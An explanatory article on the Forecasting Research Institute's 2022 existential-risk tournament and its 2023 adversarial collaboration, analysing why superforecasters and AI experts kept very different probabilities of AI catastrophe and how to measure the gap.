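# Why superforecasters and AI experts still disagree about AI catastrophe after long discussion, and how wide a range of probabilities that justifies

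## The two groups, the question, and what a range of probabilities is

In April and May 2023, two groups that disagreed about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), 22 people in all, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating together. At the end, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% in one group and 20% in the other. A tournament with 169 participants the year before had also ended with few people changing their minds.

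The Forecasting Research Institute, which the economist Ezra Karger runs with Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, organised both studies. The first was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT, or the 2022 tournament), which covered nuclear war and engineered diseases as well as AI. The second was a smaller follow-up on AI alone, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* in March 2024. It was an adversarial collaboration between 11 "skeptics", who thought the risk low, and 11 "concerned" participants, who thought it high. A median is the middle answer in a group, with half the members giving a higher figure and half a lower one.

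### Superforecasters and domain experts

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The label comes from a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Forecasting tournaments are competitions on equal terms that reveal which people, teams or algorithms give more accurate probabilities on which topics (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014, *Forecasting Tournaments*). For this one, IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, funded five university teams to forecast hundreds of political, economic and military events, most of which resolved within 12 months, according to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*. A typical question was whether the Turkish government would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan from prison before 1 April 2013.

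IARPA judged the teams by the Brier score, which *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* explains as a sum of squared errors, so a lower score is better. Each error is the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% has an error of 0.2, which adds 0.04 to the score, while a forecaster who gave it 20% has an error of 0.8, which adds 0.64.

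Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won by putting its top performers together in elite teams each year, a method described in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015). After the first year, these were the top 2% of forecasters, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. Some of them must have been lucky, and luck does not carry over from year to year, so their scores should have fallen back toward the average. That did not happen for two years running, which is good evidence of skill, though not that superforecasters are a separate kind of person. As the blog Slate Star Codex pointed out in a 2016 book review, 2% of forecasters will always be in the top 2%, and nobody has shown a gap between them and the people just below.

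All of this skill was shown on short-range questions. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most research on human forecasting concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and that in one large comparison of superforecasters with other people the average question stayed open for 214 days. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger adds that most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions whose true answer lies between 20% and 80%. The AI question falls outside both ranges because it runs to 2100 and many of the answers are below 1%.

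In these studies, a domain expert is someone the organisers chose for their knowledge of a subject such as AI, whether or not they had a record of accurate forecasting. For the 2022 tournament, two analysts sorted the applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disputed cases. The experts they admitted included well-published AI researchers from leading laboratories, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and think-tank researchers who study extinction risks in general. Only about 30 answered the AI questions as AI experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which AI risk is a leading cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from the tournament report, which readers quoted in comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential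 Risks"*. According to the same report, the people who signed up do not represent the experts in their fields.

In the adversarial collaboration, the term was even narrower. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study.

The second study compared skeptics with concerned participants, a split that only roughly matched superforecasters against experts. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts, while several of the concerned had strong public records on short-run questions. More important, the organisers recruited people whose views were far apart. The skeptics had put AI extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament, and the organisers expected the concerned to put existential catastrophe above 10%.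 Because the groups were picked this way, the gap of more than a hundredfold between them is weak evidence of how far apart the two professions are. In the 2022 tournament, where nobody selected for opinion, the superforecasters' and experts' medians for AI extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of about eight.

### Three outcomes with similar names

The two studies put numbers on three different events.

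| Term | Study | What has to happen by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2022 tournament | More than 10% of humans die within five years |
| Extinction | 2022 tournament | The human population falls below 5,000 |
| Existential catastrophe | Adversarial collaboration | Humanity dies out, or a collapse begins that keeps world GDP under $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars), or the population under 1 million, for at least a million years |

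The last two differ in meaning, though they look like near-synonyms. Suppose a war fought with AI weapons leaves 4,000 survivors, whose descendants repopulate the planet over some thousands of years. That is extinction under the 2022 tournament's definition, but it is not an existential catastrophe under the adversarial collaboration's, because humanity recovers. If half a million people survived instead and their numbers never grew again, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction. If AI systems took control of the world while leaving eight billion people alive and prosperous, none of the three would have occurred, although many people who worry about AI have something like this in mind. One concerned participant lowered an estimate during the study after moving some probability from existential catastrophe to AI "takeover".

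The adversarial collaboration also defined "cause". AI causes a catastrophe if more than 80% of a panel of the funder's researchers believe that the catastrophe would not have happened without developments in AI after 2022. This definition is broad enough to include a catastrophe in which terrorists used a recent AI model to design a lethal virus, even if the AI had no goals of its own.

Mixing up catastrophe and extinction can create or erase a disagreement. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the 2022 medians for AI by 2100. The superforecasters put catastrophe at 2.13% and extinction at 0.38%, while the AI experts put them at 12% and 3%. The experts' figures are therefore about six times as high for catastrophe and eight times as high for extinction. Comparing the superforecasters' figure for catastrophe with the experts' figure for extinction makes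 the groups seem nearly to agree, and the reverse comparison makes them differ by a factor of more than 30. Figures from outside the two studies may also measure different events. The philosopher Toby Ord's widely quoted 10% for AI, from his book *The Precipice* (2020), is the chance that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed by 2120. That is a broader event with a later deadline, and Hadshar warns against comparing Ord's figure directly with the tournament's numbers.

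Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the tournament's designers spent about six months on definitions. They had found that earlier writers used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

### What an adversarial collaboration is for

An adversarial collaboration gives opponents a joint task, often under a neutral umpire, rather than having them compete to win over an audience. As Rosenberg and colleagues describe the method, each side first shows that it can state the other's view fairly. Then the two sides agree in advance on what kinds of data would move each of them toward the other. In the AI study, this second step became a search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the long-run risk. The organisers wanted cruxes that resolve by 2030 because waiting until 2100 to learn who was right would be impractical.

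If people disagree because they have misunderstood each other, the first step should narrow the gap. If they disagree about something observable, the second should replace a dispute about the end of the century with a short list of things to watch for. In this case, the participants could summarise each other's arguments well but still kept to their forecasts, and the cruxes they found accounted for only a small part of the gap.

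### Credences, credal sets and width

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a single probability. Someone whose credence in rain tomorrow is 3% considers three cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains. Participants in both studies gave one credence for each question.

An onlooker can answer with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. A credal set is the set of probabilities a person has not ruled out, and its smallest and largest values are the lower and upper probability. Someone who reads the adversarial collaboration and keeps every probability between the two groups' final medians has a lower probability of 0.12% and an upper probability of 20%.

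Keeping that set is different from being unsure which group is right and giving each an even chance. Even chances average out to a single credence of about 10%, and someone who holds it should act just like someone who believed 10% all along. Someone who keeps the credal set has assigned no such weights, and this can affect decisions. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk exceeds 0.05%, every probability in the set favours it, and the disagreement between the groups does not matter. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk exceeds 5%, only part of the set favours it. Philosophers dispute whether a rational person may leave that second choice unsettled.

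The width of a credal set is the distance between its lower and upper probability, in percentage points or as a ratio. Between the two medians, the width is about 20 points, or a ratio of 167. One must always say which measure is used, because the choice can reverse a finding. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked for the chance that AI kills more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and they describe these forecasts as closer together than those for existential catastrophe. The medians were 1% for the skeptics and 32% for the concerned, so the ratio is smaller (32 against 167) but the gap in percentage points is larger (31 against 20).

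Ratios are also very sensitive to the bottom of the range. The individual forecasts at the end of the study ran from 0.0001% to 55%. An onlooker who kept all of them would have a range 55 percentage points wide, less than three times the gap between the medians, but the highest forecast would be 550,000 times the lowest.

### Odds and log odds

Percentage points make small probabilities look alike, and ratios run into trouble at the other end, where 50% can double but 60% cannot. A third scale avoids both problems. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), so that 20% becomes 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. The log odds are the logarithm of that number. With natural logarithms:

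| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | −6.91 |
| 0.12% | 1 to 832 | −6.72 |
| 0.2% | 1 to 499 | −6.21 |
| 15% | 1 to 5.67 | −1.73 |
| 18% | 1 to 4.56 | −1.52 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | −1.39 |

If a skeptic moves from 0.1% to 0.2% and a concerned participant moves from 15% to 18%, the concerned participant's change is 30 times as large in percentage points (3 against 0.1). On the log odds scale, the skeptic's change is about three times as large (0.69 against 0.22).

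The second comparison matters because of Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a probability. Under this rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not. On the log scale, multiplying becomes adding, so a given piece of evidence moves everyone by the same amount, wherever they start. Evidence that is twice as probable if catastrophe is coming moves the skeptic from 0.1% to 0.2% and a person at 15% to 26%. In percentage points, the skeptic seems to have barely responded, even though both changed their odds by the same factor.

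Under the rule, evidence moves two people by equal steps only if they agree on the likelihood ratio, and two people can look at the same AI system and disagree about that ratio. The scale still measures how far apart the groups ended. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a skeptic would have to multiply the odds by 208, which takes nearly eight independent pieces of evidence that each double the odds.

### The onlooker's question

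Someone who has to set a research budget or draft a law on AI can't spend 80 hours on the argument, as the median skeptic did. They have to rely on two informed groups who heard each other out and still disagreed. One group has a record of accuracy on other kinds of question, and the other knows the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate on the 38 tournament questions that have since resolved. Adopting one group's probability requires a reason to discount the other's, and choosing a number in between requires a rule for finding it, because the midpoint in percentage points is not the midpoint in log odds. Keeping the whole range avoids both commitments, but it gives no answer when the two ends of the range would lead to different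 decisions.

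## The 2022 tournament: design, incentives and how little forecasts moved

The organisers of the 2022 tournament hoped that months of argument would bring superforecasters and experts to something like agreement, which would have made a range of probabilities much less necessary. When Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021, they could find no systematic survey of how likely a large group of informed people considered the various threats to humanity. They wanted to create one, and to see whether people who thought about these questions together would converge. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this turned out to be harder than expected.

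The tournament report counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Hadshar reverses the two numbers, but also reports that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there must have been more than 80. The organisers chose experts roughly in proportion to the number of questions on each subject, so AI had about 30 and nuclear war only about ten.

The tournament had 59 questions. Every participant had to forecast the existential risks, with deadlines of 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also received a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024, and could choose to answer more. A few people answered all 59.

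### Four stages

In the first stage, participants worked alone and entered their probabilities before they could see anyone else's. This gave the organisers a baseline unaffected by discussion.

In the second stage, the organisers put superforecasters and experts into separate teams on an online platform. The expert teams mixed subjects, so an AI researcher might discuss AI with specialists in pandemics or nuclear weapons. After the discussion, each person could submit a new forecast.

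The two groups met in the third stage, when the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts. Members of the merged teams argued and then forecast again. In the fourth stage, participants saw the forecasts and arguments of the other teams and could revise one last time. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Participants gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage, and each team summarized its members' main arguments. Altogether they wrote more than five million words. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2023) estimates that the typical participant spent dozens of hours across all the subjects.

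### Paying people to forecast the year 2100

For questions that resolve by 2030, the organisers could reward accuracy directly. They put part of their grant in escrow to pay bonuses in 2024 and 2030, using a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score has this property. Someone who believes that an event has probability p, but reports q, can expect a penalty of

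p(1−q)² + (1−p)q² = p(1−p) + (q−p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when q equals p, so honesty is the best policy.

This doesn't work for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Few people will work harder today for a small bonus that arrives in 78 years. Worse, prizes could be paid only if humanity survived, and in that case the best-scoring forecast is 0%, whatever the forecaster believed.

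Even without the long wait, forecasters would have little incentive to report small probabilities accurately. By the formula above, reporting 80% when you believe 50% adds 0.09 to the expected penalty, while reporting 0.38% (the superforecasters' median for extinction) when you believe 3% (the AI experts' median) adds only 0.0007. Karger also pointed out to Rodriguez and Harris that if a set of very unlikely events all fail to happen, nobody can tell whether the person who said 1% or the person who said one in a million was right.

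Shortly before the tournament began, Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit existential risk badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. They proposed adding "intersubjective" measures, which test how well people predict one another's judgments, and favoured one called reciprocal scoring. In the tournament, participants gave their own probability for each long-range question and predicted both the superforecasters' and the experts' answers. The organisers could score those predictions as soon as the forecasts were in.

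Forecasters paid to match a well-informed group whose answer they can't see should try to work out the truth, because that is a good way to guess what the group will say. The choice of group matters because someone paid to predict what a random passer-by thinks about a hard question might do best to answer 50%. Karger described an experiment on short-range questions in which 500 members of the public forecast without incentives, 500 earned money for accuracy, and 500 earned money for matching a panel of superforecasters. The two groups with incentives did about equally well, and both beat the group without them.

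That is encouraging, but the panel was likely to get the answers to the experiment's questions roughly right. Where the panel may be wrong, reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting its mistakes. A participant who is convinced that the risk of extinction is 20% and that superforecasters underrate it earns most by predicting a superforecaster median well below 1%. This is why the organisers asked separately for people's own beliefs, and the published medians are mostly those beliefs. Hadshar describes the long-range forecasts as incentivised, which is true of the predictions of other people's forecasts, but no money depended on the 3% and 0.38% figures.

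The tournament also rewarded persuasion, paying cash prizes to the participants whose comments and explanations were voted most useful by their team-mates. This gave participants a financial reason to argue well and understand the other side, but no financial reason to move toward the other side's view.

### What the groups forecast

These were the final medians for AI, as Hadshar reports them:

| AI risk | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
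|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters'. That ratio falls to 37 for 2050 and 8 for 2100, while the gap in percentage points grows from 0.02 for 2030 to 2.6 for 2100. The superforecasters placed more than nine-tenths of their risk of extinction this century after 2050, compared with a little under two-thirds for the experts.

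AI was where the groups differed most in percentage points, and comparing it with the other risks helps to narrow down why:

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of people | 4% | 10.25% | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of people | 3.62% | 8.14% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
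| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |

"Experts" means specialists in the subject, except in the two rows for any cause, where it means all the experts. The pathogen figures come from Clancy and use a threshold of 1% of humanity, instead of the 10% used for the others. Even so, the gap between superforecasters and experts is smaller for pathogens than for AI.

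AI divided the experts and superforecasters most in percentage points, but the gap stands out much less as a ratio. For extinction, the ratio of expert to superforecaster forecasts was about the same for nuclear risks as for AI, and far larger for biology. Clancy converted the tournament's forecasts about dangerous biotechnology into annual risks and found that the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 140 times the superforecasters'. The ratios suggest that the groups disagreed about human extinction in general.

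The two groups agreed about extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids, with both medians close to 0.004%. Karger had thought beforehand that experts might be worse calibrated and overstate every small probability, and this result counts against that. The geological record supplies a base rate for these natural risks, and both groups used it. They disagreed about risks that people create, for which there is no such record.

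The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave high probabilities of catastrophe from AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too. Karger suggested that some people may think civilisation is fragile while others think it recovers from most things, or that some may be gloomier by temperament. But forecasts would also be correlated if some people expected AI to make bioweapons easier to build, even if they weren't pessimistic in general.

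The superforecasters considered AI a significant risk by their own standards. They thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe this century (4% against 2.13%), but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. The one exception Hadshar reports is that in the survey after the tournament, the superforecasters gave more to nuclear risk than to AI when dividing $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing. The two groups' probabilities of extinction from AI differed by a factor of eight, which could easily change how much to spend, but they agreed on which risk should get the most extra money.

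### How far the medians moved

The best evidence of movement concerns AI extinction by 2100, for which Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris the medians from the first stage and the last:

| AI extinction by 2100 | First stage | Last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Gap in percentage points | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Ratio | 12 | 8 |
| Gap in log odds | 2.54 | 2.09 |

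In percentage points, the groups closed about half of the gap. In log odds, they closed less than a fifth of it.

Both groups became less worried over those months, and their medians moved closer only because the experts' fell faster. This doesn't look much like a compromise, because if each side had given some weight to the other's view, the superforecasters' median should have risen. The direction of the changes is therefore as informative as their size.

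Persuasion may not explain even the fall in the experts' forecasts. Karger thought they might have been reacting to news, since AI safety was getting more attention at the time. The fall is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats the forecasts as independent, and the experts had been talking to one another for months. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement put the dropout rates at 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. If about half the experts left, their first and last medians may describe different people. Karger called this a big problem for measuring changes of mind, but not for the final figures, because those who stayed hardly moved and those who left probably wouldn't have moved much either.

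The groups also converged somewhat on extinction from AI by 2050 and on extinction from any cause. Nobody can tell whether they converged on the 45 shorter-range questions, because too few people entered an early forecast to compare with their final one. Karger considers this a design flaw. It matters because one would expect facts and arguments to influence forecasts most on near-term questions.

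Karger read many of the exchanges as they happened. In some, one person pointed out a fact that another had overlooked, and the other changed a forecast. In others, an expert would cite Ord's estimates, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence, and the two would get no further. The team summaries that Hadshar collected often show similar stalemates. In one dispute, which no observation available in 2022 could have settled, skeptics wrote that killing everyone would be a huge logistical task and that an AI would have little reason to hunt down people in remote places. Worried participants replied with possible methods, from engineered diseases to technologies not yet invented, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once.

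### Confirmation-seeking as an explanation

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal article on the tournament, that neither side materially moved the other. They would find this puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents, who adjust their odds to each clue about the distant future, but less so if the participants were "boundedly rational", meaning people with limited time and attention who look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Someone who forecasts next year's election has to keep that habit in check because the result may soon embarrass them, a risk that someone forecasting for 2100 doesn't face.

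If this explanation is right, the same people should be more restrained about the near future than about the distant future. Karger and colleagues found this pattern. The participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts, but their short-range forecasts were not unusual. They also overestimated how much long-range AI risk other people would forecast.

The first of these findings is weaker evidence than it looks. Someone who believes that AI will improve at an accelerating rate could, without any bias, make unremarkable forecasts for the next two years and alarming ones for the next thirty. Karger made a similar point to Rodriguez and Harris, that near the start of a curve it is hard to tell whether it is flat or exponential.

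The overestimates are harder to explain away, because participants had money at stake on those predictions and the organisers could check them immediately. If worried participants wrongly expected others to share their worry, they misjudged how persuasive their case was, but they could still be right about AI. A skeptic who assumed that everyone else was skeptical would have made the same error in reasoning and still scored well, because most superforecasters were skeptical.

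The same problem affects some apparent evidence for the low estimates. Hadshar reports that participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of disaster themselves. Among the top fifth of superforecasters on this measure, the median probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of experts, a group of five people, it was 0.24%, lower than the median for superforecasters as a whole. Superforecasters were better than experts at predicting others' forecasts overall, but no better at predicting experts' forecasts. Their advantage came entirely from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have been discussing forecasts with one another for years.

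Confirmation-seeking would keep skeptics from changing their minds as much as it keeps worried participants from changing theirs. So even if the journal article's explanation is correct, it doesn't help an onlooker choose between 0.38% and 3%. It does make the participants' persistence weaker evidence. They may have kept their forecasts through months of criticism because the criticism was weak, or because they weren't really testing their views against it.

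### Objections from participants and readers

One objection is that the tournament's probabilities may depend on how the forecasters were asked for them. The organisers also surveyed several hundred members of the public, whose median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the figures for the two groups in the tournament. When the organisers showed the same people a list of known low probabilities, such as the chance of dying from a lightning strike, and asked again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement asked whether the tournament's figures might be artefacts of the same kind, since people who answer in percentages may not consider probabilities below 1%.

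An employee of the institute replied in a personal capacity that the effect was probably smaller for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities, and for experts, who mostly had settled views. That is plausible, but when Karger spoke to Rodriguez and Harris in 2024, the institute had not yet run the test on either group. It is also unclear whether the public's second set of answers was better than the first. When the organisers removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose whichever number was now the lowest, and they may have meant only "very unlikely". Still, a change of format moved the public's median by a factor of 600,000, while the medians of the two groups in the tournament, 0.38% and 3%, differed by a factor of eight. The truth may therefore lie outside the range between those two medians.

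Others doubted that the participants were typical of their groups. One reader suggested that joining a forecasting tournament is an odd choice for an expert, though not for a superforecaster, so the experts who joined may be unusually open to strange ideas, including human extinction. Karger thought selection also worked in the opposite direction. The most worried experts may have felt that they had better uses for 50 hours, such as reducing the risks. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be interesting, so those who accepted may have been more worried than superforecasters in general. The true gap between the groups could therefore be wider or narrower than the measured one, and the tournament has no data on the people who stayed away.

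The blogger Scott Alexander objected that many participants had probably never met the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, shared with many other questions, was too little time to absorb them. But the Forecasting Research Institute reported that few of even the most active participants changed their minds, and they must have seen more of the arguments. The AI experts' forecasts also count against the objection, because they were the group most likely to know the arguments already and their median fell after discussion. Alexander may still be right about the superforecasters, since a person could be very active across 59 questions and spend only a few hours on AI.

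Peter McCluskey, who took part, complained that the participants had little expertise in machine learning. This is easy to believe, since only about 30 AI experts were divided among all the teams, and their publications or work history on AI need not have involved building machine learning systems. A less worried participant made the same complaint about the people who were most afraid of AI. It is unclear whether more expertise would have raised or lowered the medians. On the questions that have resolved so far, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no correlation between accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, although most of those questions did not test knowledge of machine learning.

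Participants complained most often about the discussion. Damien Laird has had many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their views, but he could not remember one in a comment thread where people reply hours or days later. Throughout the tournament, he wanted to set up a chat server and calls to dig into the disagreements. Another participant, commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, described how motivation declined. One early forecast about pandemics took about 90 minutes. Feedback often took more than a week, by which time the reasoning behind the forecast had faded from memory. The participant's teammates were about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames.

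Karger accepted much of this. He thought the best conversations on the platform were excellent, but the worst reminded him of two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. If he ran the tournament again, he would ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But he pointed out that critics can say of any study that people should have spent longer on it, and that this one had already obtained more engagement from experts and superforecasters than earlier work on the same risks. The 22-person study of 2023 tested whether better discussion would close the gap, but only for AI.

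## The adversarial collaboration: eight weeks of discussion between 22 people

Participants in the 2022 tournament had complained about slow comment threads, too many subjects and team-mates who stopped taking part. The follow-up ran from 1 April to 31 May 2023 and covered only AI. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited just 22 people so that each could give the subject more time, and had them argue on video calls as well as in writing.

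### Recruitment

All 11 skeptics had taken part in the tournament, where they gave human extinction from AI by 2100 a probability below 1%. They had also impressed the organisers or other participants there with their reasoning and willingness to cooperate. Nine were superforecasters, a group in which forecasts that low were normal.

The concerned participants were less typical of AI experts. The organisers expected their forecasts to be above 10%, while AI experts' median forecast for extinction in the tournament was 3%. Open Philanthropy's staff recommended or approved the experts in this group, some of whom came from research organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch.

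### Reading, threads and calls

The organisers asked participants to work three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour, up to the weekly limit of ten. Over the eight weeks, the median skeptic worked 80 hours, the paid maximum, and the median concerned participant worked 31.

Part of this difference came from preparation that only the skeptics did. They read *Most Important Century*, a series of essays in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues that AI could make this century decisive for humanity's future. They also read other material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff suggested. Most of them attended three one-hour question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

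Most of the argument took place on an online forum. Moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when an exchange became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, where they summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Of a possible 44 calls, the institute's staff moderated about 35, each an hour long, and a few pairs talked without a moderator. So each participant had at most about four hours of one-to-one conversation with the other side, and spent the rest of the time reading, writing and forecasting.

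Participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes. Every two weeks, the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into forecasting questions for participants to answer in ten minutes each. They later asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's public *adversarial-collab* repository contains these forecasts, with aliases in place of names, and the code for analysing them.

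### The forecasts before and after

These were the groups' probabilities of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100:

| Group | Time | Median | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | Start | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Skeptics | End | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | Start | 25% | 28.4% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned | End | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

(The individual forecasts that Rosenberg and colleagues list give a final mean of 23.4% for the concerned group, slightly below the published 23.8%.)

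All 22 people gave a forecast at the start and at the end, so dropouts can't explain the changes, though they might in the tournament. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose while their mean fell because the mean depends mostly on the highest forecasts, and the two skeptics who began with the highest forecasts both lowered them.

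The two groups' forecasts never overlapped, but by the end the highest skeptic forecast was 2% and the lowest concerned forecast was 2.4%. Within the skeptic group, the highest final forecast was 20,000 times the lowest, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of 167. Participants on the same side also disagreed a good deal about the cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that they were measuring many views of AI risk rather than two.

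Ten participants put the risk above 5% at the start of the discussion, and the same ten did at the end. The discussion therefore changed nothing for someone whose decision depends on whether the risk exceeds 5%.

### Who changed their forecasts, and why

Sixteen participants ended with a different number from the one they started with:

| Group | Start | End | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | An AI takeover might leave humans alive |
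| Concerned | 60% | 30% | Growing public concern makes a slowdown more likely |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | Relevant people took the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | *Homo sapiens* had a less deadly record with related species than expected |
| Concerned | 21% | 18% | Had not previously allowed for regulation |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | None |
| Skeptic | 3% | 2% | Went up after discussing what AI systems might want, then down on expecting regulation to stall AI |
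| Skeptic | 1.5% | 1% | Consistency with answers to another question |
| Skeptic | 0.4% | 1.1% | The period when AI is overtaking humans is dangerous, and AI may not care about people |
| Skeptic | 0.2% | 0.1% | Had been "hedging up" |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.12% | AI's development is uncertain, and people may come to depend on it |
| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.2% | Closer reading of the definition, and worry among AI developers |
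| Skeptic | 0.1% | 0.02% | None for the fall, which a later rise partly reversed because most others were higher |
| Skeptic | 0.05% | 0.07% | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptic | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | Expected any future change of mind to be upward |
| Skeptic | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | Typing error |

The study took place shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, when politicians and the public were starting to react. Rosenberg and colleagues count three of the six reductions in the concerned group as responses to this. The participant who went from 60% to 30%, the largest drop in the study, cited the shift in public opinion and a statement on AI risk by leading figures in the field. The one who went from 25% to 20% cited how seriously the relevant people were taking the problem. The third case is less clear. The participant who went from 21% to 18% wrote of having thought more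 deeply about regulation, which a skeptic's argument could have prompted as easily as the news.

The reaction to GPT-4 greatly affects the headline result. Each group had 11 people, so the median is the sixth-highest forecast. In the concerned group, the same participant held that rank before and after, and moved from 25% to 20%. If this person had stayed at 25%, the group's median would have too, despite the other five reductions. The skeptics' median also rose only because one person went from 0.1% to 0.12%.

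The discussion changed some forecasts, but not every change meant that one side had persuaded the other. The participant who went from 65% to 55% credited the forum and the crux questions, but also put 10% on an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone. The two figures add up to the original 65%, so this participant seems to have reclassified some of the risk rather than become less worried. One skeptic doubled their forecast, partly because they noticed that a collapse this century leading to extinction in the next would count as an existential catastrophe.

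The skeptic who moved most clearly toward the other side on the substance nearly tripled their forecast, from 0.4% to 1.1%. They had come to worry about a period when AI systems have growing control over people but are not yet clearly superior, and compared it to the "Thucydides trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens a ruling one.

On a call, another skeptic estimated a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and then realised that the forecast must already be too low. Under Bayes' rule, today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities you expect to hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each. Someone who thinks their forecast may rise but won't fall has an average above today's figure and should raise it now. The skeptic first proposed a tenfold increase, then went further,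 "with frankly very little in the way of logic". Forecasts this small call for caution, because the skeptic had no real way to choose between one in a million and one in ten million, yet that choice would change any ratio between the groups tenfold.

The skeptics as a group didn't become more concerned. If we leave out the two who began at a millionth of a percent or less, the average probability among the other nine fell slightly, measured in log odds.

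### How much of the gap closed

Rosenberg and colleagues describe the change in the medians as "mild convergence" in one place and write in another that the groups "converged very little". The size of the change depends heavily on the scale:

| Scale | Gap at start | Gap at end | Share closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 24.9 | 19.9 | 20% |
| Ratio of probabilities | 250 | 167 | 33% |
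| Log odds | 5.81 | 5.34 | 8% |

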